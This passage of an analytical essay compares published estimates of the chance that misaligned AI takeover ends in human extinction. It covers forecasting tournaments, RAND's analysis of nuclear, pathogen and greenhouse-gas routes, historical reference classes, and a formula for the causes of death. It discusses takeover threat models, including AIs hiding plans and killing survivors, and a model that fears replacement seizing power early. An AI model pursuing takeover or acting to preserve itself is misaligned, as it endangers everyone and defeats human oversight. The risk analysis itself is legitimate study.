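| Good for humans, but with some other moral disaster, such as widespread abuse of digital minds | 6% |
| Aligned AI and a really great future | 5% |
| A dictatorship that a human set up by misusing AI | 4% |
| A misaligned rogue AI has driven all humans extinct | 1% |
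| Something else has driven all humans extinct | 2% |

The rows add up to 100%, so the 1% is separate from the 9%. A rogue AI has therefore either taken over or killed everyone in 10% of these futures, and the implied chance of extinction is

0.01 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 10%

Greg Colbourn, who had asked for the forecast, instead took the 1% to be part of the 9%. That would leave 8% in which humans were still around and make the chance of extinction 1/9, or 11%.

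Rounding matters more than that. If Wildeford rounded each probability to the nearest whole number, the true values could range from 0.5% and 9.5% to 1.5% and 8.5%, so the conditional chance could be between 5% and 15%. His last row could also include some takeovers, since it covers "some other AI scenario" as well as nuclear war and biological risks. If all of that row's 2% came from takeovers, the conditional chance would rise to 3/12, or 25%.

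The forecast describes the world on a single date, so it doesn't distinguish between people who are safe under a rogue AI and people it hasn't killed yet. Wildeford's median date for the arrival of AI that could cause an existential catastrophe by itself was 2054, with a long tail beyond 2100, so some of the takeovers in his forecast might come very late in the century. Colbourn asked whether the AI took decades to wipe everyone out, kept uploads, had some limit on its abilities that left humans with a role in the economy, or partly shared human values. Wildeford doesn't seem to have answered, though these possibilities have very different implications for whether people would survive beyond 2100.

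Wildeford called the forecast very tentative and said he didn't know how seriously anyone should take it. The 73% for a world much like 2023 looks especially dated after three years of rapid progress in AI. The 73% drops out of the division, so it doesn't affect the result directly. But someone who expected slow progress may also have been picturing weaker AIs than forecasters picture now.

Wildeford's condition is stricter than MacAskill's because it requires a rogue AI acting on its own initiative. He also assumes a single power is in control, so no other AIs are left to fight it for the planet, or to step in if it doesn't care about people. The argument that a few caring AIs are enough to protect humanity therefore can't explain his 10%. Either the ruling AI has some reason to leave people alive, or it hasn't killed them yet by 2100.

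## Forecasters, historical comparisons and RAND: how hard it is to kill everyone

The world's eight billion people are spread across every continent, some in places that no army or epidemic would easily reach. Many people who doubt that AI will cause extinction start from this fact rather than from a view about what an AI would want. It influenced the forecasts in a large 2022 tournament on existential risk, and it is the basis of a 2025 study at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A 2023 collection of historical comparisons also gave a low chance of extinction, but a much higher chance of AI taking control.

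The forecasts, the historical comparisons and RAND's work mostly concern a world in which people still hold power. An AI that had already taken over would have more time and resources, and would not need to hide.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar subjects. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about political and economic events a year or two ahead. Participants argued in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts over four stages. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 for decades, so FRI rewarded people for correctly predicting the other participants' forecasts.

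Participants separately estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and the chance that it would cause extinction, which included any fall in the population to below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reported the medians below. The last column shows the extinction figure divided by the catastrophe figure.

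| Group | By | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 6% |
| AI experts | 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| AI experts | 2100 | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| Superforecasters | 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
| Superforecasters | 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |

Based on the median forecasts for 2100, extinction is about a quarter as likely as catastrophe for the experts and a bit under a fifth as likely for the superforecasters. The two groups disagreed widely about how dangerous AI is, but much less about how often an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction. These ratios are only a rough guide, because dividing one median by another doesn't give the ratio that a typical participant had in mind. They are also higher for later dates, perhaps because participants expected later AI to be more powerful.

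The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, which implies that a nuclear catastrophe would have just under a 2% chance of leading to extinction. For engineered pathogens, the equivalent figure was about 1%. So even the group that worried least about AI thought an AI catastrophe was roughly ten times as likely as a nuclear one to kill nearly everyone.

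Participants with low forecasts argued that the logistics of killing everyone would be extremely hard and that people would defend themselves. They also said that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would gain little from the effort of killing them. One participant, quoted on the AISafety.info page *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, said that perhaps the most common argument against extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 humans. Others thought that an AI might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone.

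Forecasters with higher estimates listed bioweapons, nuclear weapons, nanobots and attacks on supply chains, and noted that an AI might only need to succeed once. They also considered unintended deaths. An AI could use up resources that people need or cool the planet for its own purposes, and AIs could fight each other and kill humans in the process.

### Why a quarter isn't the chance of extinction given takeover

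The experts' 25% and Greenblatt's 25% measure different things. The experts' figure is the share of AI catastrophes that cause extinction, and a catastrophe needn't involve a takeover. For example, terrorists could use AI to design a virus that kills a billion people. A takeover also wouldn't meet the tournament's definition of catastrophe if the AI killed 5% of humanity, or killed most people slowly over a century.

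Suppose an expert gives the median answers of 12% and 3%, and thinks that only a takeover could cause extinction. If half of the catastrophes are takeovers and no other takeovers happen, the chance of extinction given takeover is

3 / 6 = 50%

If instead every catastrophe is a takeover, and there is another 18% chance of a takeover that kills relatively few people, it is

3 / (12 + 18) = 10%

The tournament asked no question that would tell us which of these is closer to what the experts believed.

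The tournament's definition of extinction also differs from Greenblatt's. If an AI kept only 4,000 people alive, in captivity, that would count as extinction under the tournament's definition but not under his. The tournament also covered only the years up to 2100, while he allows 300 years from the takeover.

FRI came somewhat closer to the conditional question in a survey after the tournament. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. The superforecasters who answered had previously given a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. Under the new assumption, they gave 1% for extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The experts, who had previously given 2%, now gave 6% and 7%. The new question covered extinction from any cause, which may account for a little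 of the increase.

Such AI could exist without taking over. A superforecaster who says 3%, and thinks that a takeover is the only way for humanity to die out, could believe that AI takes over 10% of the time and kills everyone in 30% of those cases. Or they could believe that it takes over half the time and kills everyone in 6% of those cases. The superforecasters' figure tripled when they looked another century ahead, which suggests they think some of the risk comes after 2100.

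### How much weight the forecasts can bear

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants badly underestimated progress in AI. Across questions about three AI benchmarks and whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. AI systems reached gold level at the Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

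The AISafety.info page *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* suggests that low forecasts of AI risk may largely reflect this scepticism about progress. The superforecasters gave only a 3.75% chance that AI would be transforming the economy by 2070, with growth of at least 15% in a year. Such doubts would lower the forecasts for both catastrophe and extinction, so they partly cancel when we divide the extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast. Some effect remains because someone who pictures a weak AI will also expect it to have more trouble reaching the last few thousand people.

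The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, which covered topics from AI to hydrogen prices, so these results don't show that the experts were better forecasters. The more accurate individuals also didn't tend towards either high or low estimates of long-term risk.

FRI had hoped that skill at predicting other people's answers might identify good long-range forecasters. The best fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave medians of 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the best fifth of experts gave 3% and 0.24%. The extinction medians are therefore only 5% and 8% of the catastrophe medians. But that group of experts had just five members. Superforecasters are also a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, which would help them guess each other's answers whether or not those answers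 are right.

Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* raise doubts about both groups' numbers. About 42% of experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. One commenter pointed to a separate survey of the public, in which asking for extinction risk as odds (such as "1 in 1,000") instead of a percentage lowered the answers about a million-fold. An FRI employee expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. That's plausible, but even a tenfold drop in the extinction answers alone would turn a ratio of 25% into 2.5%.

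Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over months of discussion, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts of AI catastrophes from a new panel, collected in May and June 2026 using the same threshold of 10% of humanity. The median expert gave a 2% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if AI could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The report has no matching forecasts for extinction or takeover, so these figures can't replace the old ratio. Experts disagreed about whether an AI disaster would kill as many as 10% of humanity, and some expected earlier warnings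 to prompt governments to act first. Such warnings are a reason to expect fewer catastrophes, but they wouldn't help people who had already lost control of AI.

### What RAND found

The RAND study tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, and describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They considered three means, and counted only the complete elimination of the species as extinction.

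Nuclear weapons probably wouldn't kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the explosions wouldn't hit everyone, because people are too numerous and too spread out. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the warheads couldn't irradiate all the usable farmland. Vermeer expects some people would survive and could rebuild the population.

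Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand would be enough to revive the species. But the team concluded that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. What might save humanity is isolation. If the pathogens reach a share *r* of eight billion people and kill a share *k* of those they reach, then

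survivors = 8 billion × (1 − *rk*)

Two independent diseases that each kill 99.99% of the people they infect would leave about 80 people alive if they reached everyone. But if they missed one person in a thousand, at least eight million people would survive, however deadly the diseases were. Making the diseases deadlier would then no longer help the AI kill everyone, and it would have to find the communities that had shut themselves off.

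Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some other greenhouse gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide and can last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could heat the whole planet beyond what humans can survive. An AI would have to produce them without international monitors noticing.

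These results count against the team's initial hypothesis because they include two ways an AI might succeed. Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be very hard but not impossible. He gives no probability and says he was sceptical that such predictions help policymakers.

The team also identified four things an AI would need: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and the ability to keep operating without human support. The last matters because the first attack would leave survivors. If the AI depended on human engineers to run its power stations, it would stop working when they died, before it could kill everyone else.

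Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. That is true of the three he studied, but the team chose only methods of deliberate attack. They didn't study an AI that kills people as a by-product of filling the planet with factories, the route Greenblatt considers most likely.

### Historical comparisons

A forecaster who has little direct evidence can start from a reference class, a set of past events that resemble the one in question. Nothing closely resembles the arrival of AI more capable than humans, so Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), tried several imperfect comparisons. Where he could, he estimated both the chance of extinction and the share of humanity's resources that AI would capture. These are his weighted averages for the first 50 years:

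| Comparison | Extinction | Control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| A new species far more capable than others | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | Not estimated |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Defective products | 2.3% | Not estimated |
| Governments and companies | Not estimated | 20% |

Freitas-Groff trusts the comparison with species most, then the comparison with other extinction threats. Overall, he estimates the chance of extinction by 2070 at about 0.03% or 4%, and AI's share of resources at 16% or 26%, depending on which kind of average he uses. He calls the exercise rough and recommends adjusting the results, but he considers the gap between AI control and human extinction a distinctive finding.

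Some of that gap comes from which comparisons he combines. Governments and companies control a great deal while their citizens and customers stay alive, so including them raises his figure for control but not the one for extinction. Asteroids can kill people but can't run anything, so including them raises only the figure for extinction. In the comparison he trusts most, the figure for extinction is slightly higher than the one for control.

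Dividing 4% by 16% also doesn't give the chance of extinction given takeover, because his 16% is an expected share of control. It could mean a 16% chance that AI controls everything, or a certainty that AI controls about a sixth and people keep the rest, in which case there is no takeover.

The control figures also seem to contain a mistake. His estimates of AI's share of the economy after 50 years, extrapolated from automation so far, range from 34.3% to 69.3%, but he gives their average as 30.5%. An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so the true figure for control is probably somewhat higher.

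The figure for inventions depends mainly on how one counts. Humanity has never died out, so Freitas-Groff starts from a standard statistical assumption about events that nobody has observed. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, it gives the next one a chance of

0.5 / (*n* + 1)

of ending humanity. Counting 81 separate inventions gives 0.6%, about his lowest estimate. Grouping them into seven categories gives about 6%, close to his highest. The history is the same in both cases.

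### After a takeover

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that the study had the order of events wrong. An AI could first gain control, which might require few deaths, and then cause extinction by any method and over any period it chose, rather than having to kill everyone in one attack.

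The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. It killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million, and the Netherlands then surrendered. This is good evidence that control can require little killing. Most Dutch people also survived the occupation that followed, but the Nazis murdered roughly three-quarters of the country's Jews. The consequences of control depended on whom the occupiers wanted dead. Some of those who hid survived until the liberation, but nobody would come to liberate people from an AI that ruled the world.

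A takeover would change most of RAND's list of requirements:

| What RAND says an AI would need | After a takeover |
|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | Still needed for deliberate killing, but not if people die as a by-product |
| Control of the physical systems | The AI has it |
| Persuading people to help and hiding its plans | Hardly matters, since nobody can stop the AI |
| Carrying on without human support | Still needed, but the AI can wait until it has enough robots |

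The greenhouse gases become much easier to make once there are no international monitors to avoid. The number of nuclear weapons also becomes less of a constraint, because an AI in charge of the world's factories could build more than 12,000 warheads.

A commenter on the Observatory's reply objected that it should have given a concrete strategy, since even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools. The Observatory answered that a ruler can order one part of the population to kill another, and that past genocides needed little technology. This is a fair answer about killing most people, but it is less convincing about the last few thousand, because those genocides usually left survivors.

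More time would make those easier for an AI. Suppose 800,000 people survive an attack and the AI finds and kills a fifth of the remaining survivors each year. Ignoring births, the number left after *t* years is 800,000 × 0.8ᵗ, which falls below one after about 61 years. If the takeover happened in 2050, the last person would die around 2111. Under the tournament's definition, this would count as extinction by 2100 only if the population had fallen below 5,000 by then, which would take about 23 years. Under Greenblatt's definition, it would count either way.

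But an AI might not bother to search for so long. The tournament participants' point that it would gain little from killing remote people still applies after a takeover, and it is close to MacAskill's argument that killing everybody would be wasteful. The AI would have to want the survivors dead, or still fear what their descendants might build.

In reply to the tournament's argument, *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that remoteness would not protect people if the AI changed the whole planet. A nuclear explosion has a limited blast radius, and immunity can limit a pandemic, but a growing industrial civilisation may not stop until it runs short of matter and energy. Long before that, the paper argues, it could cover Earth with data centres and power plants and scorch it with their waste heat.

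A rough calculation shows how soon heat alone could become a problem. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, some 6,000 times as much power as civilisation uses now. If an AI released that much heat again at the surface, for example from nuclear fusion, the planet would have to warm until it radiated twice as much energy. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so an average of 288 kelvin, or 15°C, would become

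288 × 2^(1/4) ≈ 342 kelvin

or about 69°C, ignoring any further changes in the atmosphere. Growing 6,000-fold takes fewer than 13 doublings. If the AI doubled its power use every year, people in Antarctica and the Amazon would have little more than a decade before neither was habitable.

An AI could avoid this by building in space or growing more slowly, and the AISafety.info page accepts that people might survive if the AI cared about them even slightly. So the reply to the argument from remoteness is strong only if the AI is indifferent to people.

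RAND's findings are more useful for the period before an AI has won. They support Greenblatt's view that the takeover itself would rarely kill everyone, an outcome he gives a 5% chance. An AI still fighting for power would have only existing weapons and a few new pathogens, and it would need people to keep the electricity on, so isolated communities would have a real chance of surviving. The tournament's ratios are also most relevant to this period, since many participants seem to have had an attack in mind.

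The asteroid comparison is the least informative of the historical comparisons about what would happen to humans after a takeover. Freitas-Groff himself says it probably understates the danger, because an AI, unlike an accident, can pursue a goal. The comparison with species is more relevant because it includes what humans did to other animals after becoming dominant.

For that purpose, however, his figures need a correction. About half of the species of very large animals died out after humans arrived in their part of the world. Freitas-Groff divides that by eight, because there are eight species of great ape and the other seven don't seem to have driven anything extinct. The result is about 6%. The division makes sense if the question is how much damage a newly intelligent species does on average. If the question assumes a takeover, it should go, because humans are the only apes that took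 over. Without it, his data look like this:

| Group of animals | Share that died out or is on course to |
|---|---|
| Genera of very large animals | 67% |
| Species of very large animals | 50% |
| Species of large and medium-sized mammals | 34% |
| All mammal species, projected over the next 100 years | 16% |

These shares run from about Greenblatt's level to well above Christiano's, even though people might cite their source for an extinction risk below 4%. It isn't obvious which row suits humans best. People are large and breed slowly, like many of the animals that vanished, but no mammoth species ever had billions of members or lived on every continent. Humans also hunted many of those animals for food, and an AI wouldn't eat people. Freitas-Groff thinks these differences matter less than what the cases share, a newcomer that expands without regard for its neighbours. Humans have lately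 begun to show some regard, though, and protect a number of species they could easily wipe out.

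## Which definitions and beliefs produce the different numbers

Three published estimates come to 25%, but they measure different things, so someone could accept any one of them and reject the other two. Greenblatt's 25% is the chance that everyone dies if misaligned AI takes over. For the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, 25% is roughly the chance that an AI catastrophe, if one happened, would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The leaders at the February 2026 summit gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100.

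### The estimates side by side

The last column of the table shows how each set of definitions changes the figure compared with Greenblatt's. MIRI has no number because its August 2025 essay *The problem* only calls extinction the expected outcome if someone builds superintelligence with current methods.

| Author | Date | Condition | Outcome measured | Time limit | Figure | Comparable with Greenblatt's? |
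|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 2025 | Takeover | Every human is dead | 300 years | 25% | Baseline |
| Wildeford | 2023 | A rogue AI rules or has killed everyone | Every human is dead | End of 2100 | About 10% | Roughly; the time limit pushes it down |
| Levin | 2026 | Takeover, apparently without the bloodless ones | Extinction or a tiny captive remnant | None | 78% (reconstructed) | No; condition and outcome push it up |
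| MacAskill | 2026 | Disempowerment | The species dies out | 2100 | Below 50%, perhaps 20% or less | No; condition and time limit push it down |
| Christiano | 2023 | Takeover, including gradual ones | More than half of people die | Ten years after powerful AI | 50% | No; the outcome pushes it up, the rest down |
| MIRI | 2025 | Someone builds superintelligence | Extinction | None | No number | No; the condition pushes it down |
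| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | Fewer than 5,000 people are left | 2100 | 25% | No; pushes in both directions |
| Summit attendees | 2026 | None | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% | No; pushes in both directions |
| AI researchers | 2023 | None | Extinction or severe disempowerment, through loss of control | None | 10% | No; pushes in both directions |
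| Hubinger, in VandeHei and Allen | 2026 | None | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% | No; both push it down |

Defining the outcome broadly raises an estimate, and setting a short time limit lowers it. A broad condition usually lowers it too, because it includes futures where few people die. The tournament's condition could raise or lower the estimate, because it excludes the less deadly takeovers but includes disasters without a takeover.

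### How much the definitions explain

Greenblatt's and Christiano's estimates differ mostly because they use different definitions. Christiano estimates the chance that more than half of humanity dies. Greenblatt's edited comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* gives about 40% for that outcome, which narrows the gap between them from 25 percentage points to ten.

Christiano and Greenblatt may still disagree about how often an event that kills most humans would kill everyone. Christiano said that for deaths without a takeover he had treated "most humans die" and "humanity goes extinct" as about equally likely, which he thought was "kind of close to true". If he thinks the same about takeovers, his estimate of the chance of extinction after a takeover is close to 50%, and he and Greenblatt actually disagree.

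MacAskill looks more optimistic than Greenblatt, but that could be entirely due to definitions. Greenblatt has since explained that he imagined most deaths coming within a few years of a takeover, while full extinction might take considerably longer. Suppose that half of all disempowerment is peaceful and kills nobody, and that a fifth of the extinctions he expects would come after 2100. Under MacAskill's definitions, his 25% would then become

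0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 10%

That is half the 20% that MacAskill's more confident figure implies. The two adjustments are invented but not extreme, so MacAskill could easily be the more pessimistic of the two about hostile AI.

Unconditional estimates of extinction also depend on how likely the forecaster thinks takeover is. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, puts the chance of a takeover in the next ten years at about 35% and mostly agrees with Greenblatt about what would follow. Together these views give a 9% chance of extinction from a takeover in that period, and a less than 9% chance that everyone is dead by the end of it. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is slightly higher. If he also saw a 35% chance of takeover, his estimate would imply a chance of extinction given takeover above 29%.

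Whether surviving only as a brain scan counts as death could matter more than any of this. In a reply to Greenblatt's notes, Soares doubted that AIs selling copies of people to aliens was more than 50% likely, and expected most versions of it to include a step that most people would call death. He asked how to classify cases where the AI sells someone's copy several times, or where the aliens distort the person's mind before restoring it. Greenblatt's figures imply about a 68% chance of extinction without trade. If trade only ever saved scans, and surviving only as a scan counted as death, changing the definition alone would raise his estimate from 25% to 68%.

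Definitions can't explain MIRI's position, however. If extinction only happens through takeover, then

P(extinction | superintelligence) = P(takeover | superintelligence) × P(extinction | takeover)

MIRI's broad condition makes its view seem milder than it is. The chance of takeover can't exceed 100%, so someone who put the left-hand side at 95% would have to put extinction given takeover at 95% or higher.

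### A common formula

To compare the beliefs themselves, it helps to put them into one formula. None of the forecasters has published this one, though it follows Greenblatt's division of the causes of death:

extinction = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

Here a is the chance that everyone dies while the AI is seizing power, b the chance that industrial expansion kills everyone, and c the chance that everyone dies because an AI wants people dead. The middle term has parts of its own:

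b = g × (1 − s(1 − f)) × e

The chance that an AI has a motive to spare people is s, and the chance that this motive fails is f. The chance that people have working protection is therefore s(1 − f), and the chance that they don't is 1 − s(1 − f). The chance that expansion would be lethal without protection is g, and the share of mass deaths that leave no survivors is e.

Greenblatt gives a = 0.05, c = 0.04, s = 0.85 and f = 0.15. He doesn't give g or e, but g = 0.9 reproduces his 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, and e = 0.6 takes that down to his 15% for extinction:

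b = 0.9 × (1 − 0.85 × 0.85) × 0.6 ≈ 0.15

extinction = 1 − 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.96 ≈ 22%

That is close to his own rounded figure of 25%. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at these values. The alternative value for s, 0.125, is the midpoint of a range that a reader gave in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* at Redwood's site. The other alternative values are invented.

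| Input | Starting value | Safer value | Extinction | Deadlier value | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: everyone dies in the seizure of power | 0.05 | 0.01 | 19% | 0.30 | 43% |
| c: an AI wants people dead and kills everyone | 0.04 | 0.01 | 20% | 0.20 | 35% |
| g: expansion is lethal without protection | 0.90 | 0.50 | 16% | 1 | 24% |
| s: the AI has a motive to spare people | 0.85 | 1 | 16% | 0.125 | 53% |
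| f: the motive fails | 0.15 | 0 | 16% | 0.50 | 37% |
| e: mass death is total | 0.60 | 0.10 | 11% | 1 | 32% |

The motive to spare people makes the largest difference. With s = 0.125, setting g and e to 1 as well raises the result from 53% to 90%, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have in mind.

But 53% is already too low for someone who believes s is 0.125, because s and e depend on each other. An AI with no motive to spare anyone would presumably leave no survivors. An AI whose motive fails might still save some people, for instance if it ran out of time to build shelters. On Greenblatt's numbers, 15% of AIs have no motive and another 12.75% have one that fails (0.85 × 0.15). The average of 0.6 fits if everyone dies under all of the AIs with no motive and under about 13% of the others:

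e = (0.15 × 1 + 0.1275 × 0.13) / 0.2775 ≈ 0.60

If s falls to 0.125, 87.5% of AIs have no motive and fewer than 2% have one that fails. Mass death then almost always kills everyone, so e rises to 0.98 and the chance of extinction is about 81%. Raising g to 1 adds eight percentage points. Most of the gap between Greenblatt's estimate and near certainty therefore comes from a single belief about motives.

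For the formula to give a 95% chance of extinction with g and e at 1 and the other inputs unchanged, the chance that an AI has any motive to spare people would have to be about 6%. Christiano considers even 10% indefensibly low for the chance that an AI cares slightly about people, which is only one possible motive.

A figure as low as 10%, like Wildeford's, is hard to reach. The seizure of power and a wish to kill together already contribute almost 9%. Even if every AI had a motive to spare people, the total would be 16% if those motives failed 15% of the time. Someone who says 10% must therefore also think that such motives hardly ever fail, that expansion nearly always leaves survivors, or that the AI won't have finished by 2100.

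### Does training leave some care for humans?

People can agree completely about takeover and still disagree about s. An AI's strongest aims determine whether it tries to seize power, but much weaker aims could determine whether it keeps anyone alive.

Part of the disagreement is about whether the range of possible minds shows which ones developers are likely to create. Pessimists point out that very few possible minds would respect what existing people want. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* replied that this matters only if developers are equally likely to end up with any of them. The commenter argued that companies are trying to build something that resembles a human mind and have limited means of building anything else. A critic of this argument answered that companies grow AIs rather than build them, steering their outward behaviour and hoping that the structure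 inside corresponds to it.

The commenter is right that counting possible minds doesn't give a probability. But the critic's answer is a reason to be very uncertain about s, and someone that uncertain shouldn't be confident in either 6% or 85%.

Beliefs about trade also affect s. One argument in the comments on *quick polls on agi doom* is that an AI could spare humans, using few resources, to signal to any other superintelligence that it cooperates. The AI wouldn't need to care about people, but it would need to expect another superintelligence to learn how it had treated them. That superintelligence would also have to regard killing humans as a sign of bad faith, which is less obvious if it has killed its own makers.

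### Does slight care buy a share of resources?

The formula measures protection only by the product s(1 − f), so a motive that always fails gives no more protection than no motive. Someone could accept that nearly every AI would care a little about people and still expect nearly all of those AIs to let people die, if they think that motive would nearly always fail.

Greenblatt avoids some of this by defining a small motive as a willingness to give up a small share of resources. The commenter who compared Earth to an apple among peaches had a second argument, about plans with many steps. Imagine a model that chooses "a preserved Earth" over some other use of a galaxy 10% of the time when someone asks it for a quick answer. If carrying out the plan takes five steps, and the model could change its mind at each one, it must make the same choice every time:

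0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000

The 10% and the five steps are invented, but a model's quick answers could suggest that it cares about people, and that preference could still vanish from what it does over years. But the calculation assumes that the model chooses afresh at each step, and an AI that could commit itself to a decision would keep Earth 10% of the time.

Another commenter doubted that an AI's mixture of motives would last. Language models seem to have many motives, including some kindness, but an AI that reflects on its goals is under some pressure to make them stable, and one motive might come to determine everything it does. The commenter gave a 50% chance that AIs end up maximising whatever they want most. If that removed half of the motives Greenblatt expects, s would fall from 0.85 to 0.425. If e adjusts as before, extinction would then be about 57% likely.

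Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether an AI would give up resources just because they are a tiny fraction of what it has. People often do, but no experiment has settled whether this habit is common to advanced minds or peculiar to humans. Someone's answer therefore depends on whether they think of an AI as more like a person or an optimiser maximising a formula.

Even if a motive determines how an AI uses resources, the AI could use them for the wrong thing. One reader suggested that an AI that wanted living humans might settle for an imitation that took fewer resources, much as a plush toy can satisfy a child who wants a pet.

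### Does one AI hold power, or several?

Christiano considers war between AIs the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover, whereas *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) treats rivalry as helping people. The paper argues that misalignment and a vast difference in strength aren't enough to guarantee catastrophe, and it considers a series of cases in which humanity's position gets weaker. In the first, people can punish the AI. In the second, the AI is too strong to punish but has to compete with rivals for what people produce. In the third, it has no rivals, and in the bleakest case it also has no long-term stake in humanity.

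The two views are compatible because they make different assumptions about whether human work is valuable to AIs. If it is, rival AIs have a reason to treat people well enough to attract them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that it won't be, in which case rivals have no reason to compete for people, who are in the way of the fighting. The economic argument therefore seems strongest in the early years, before AIs can do all the work people do.

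In the formula, war raises both a and f. With a at 0.30, f at 0.50, and Greenblatt's other values unchanged, extinction is about 54% likely. If having several AIs instead guaranteed that some of them wanted to spare people and had enough power to do so, s would rise to 1 and the probability of extinction would be 16%.

Several AIs could also be dangerous whether or not they fought each other. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought they could agree on how to divide the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another compared them to the European colonial powers, which took over much of the world even though they constantly fought one another.

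How many AIs someone expects depends largely on how fast they think AI will improve. The commenter who brought up colonialism expected it to take a little over three years to go from AI doing 20% of AI research to AI doing all of it, then less than six months to reach superintelligence. They thought several competing groups were plausible, but no more than 80% likely. Their opponent argued that growth usually levels off, and listed things that might slow an AI down, including energy, capital, cooling, regulation, and the difficulty of aligning its own successors. Slow growth gives rivals time to catch up, but it would also make it more dangerous for any one AI to accept a short delay for the sake of humans. Expecting gradual progress therefore doesn't necessarily justify a lower estimate of the chance of extinction.

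### How strong is the AI when it acts?

In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science fiction writer Kaveh (2026) accepts that machines could become better than the best humans at nearly everything. Kaveh objects that people who predict extinction write tens of thousands of words about misaligned superintelligence but two or three vague paragraphs about how everyone dies. Kaveh thinks the physical world isn't like chess, where a stronger player wins even if nobody can foresee the moves. Hauling enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, Kaveh argues, and preparing a synchronised worldwide attack without anyone noticing would be logistically impossible.

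These are good reasons to doubt that everyone will be dead by 2030, and to keep *a* low. They are much weaker reasons to keep *b* low, because an AI that already held all power could wait, as the AIs do in AI 2027, the story Kaveh criticises. A few extra decades of hauling would change Hubinger's ten-year figure a lot but barely change Greenblatt's 300-year figure.

An AI might also act before it is strong because it has little time. As *quick polls on agi doom* notes, companies retire their models fairly quickly, so a model that expected to be replaced within a year might try to take over even with poor odds. Such an attempt would probably need violence, or at least the threat of it. A model that had escaped onto other computers could be patient and improve itself first, so its takeover should kill fewer people. A failed early attempt might also warn people in time to prevent a later one.

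A very capable AI has less need to kill people to win, which lowers a, but its industry is more likely to reach the last survivors, which raises e. For such an AI, with a at 0.01 and e at 1, the chance of extinction is 29%, and most of the killing happens after it has won. For a weak and desperate AI, with a at 0.30 and e at 0.10, the chance is 34%, and nearly all the killing happens during the fight for power.
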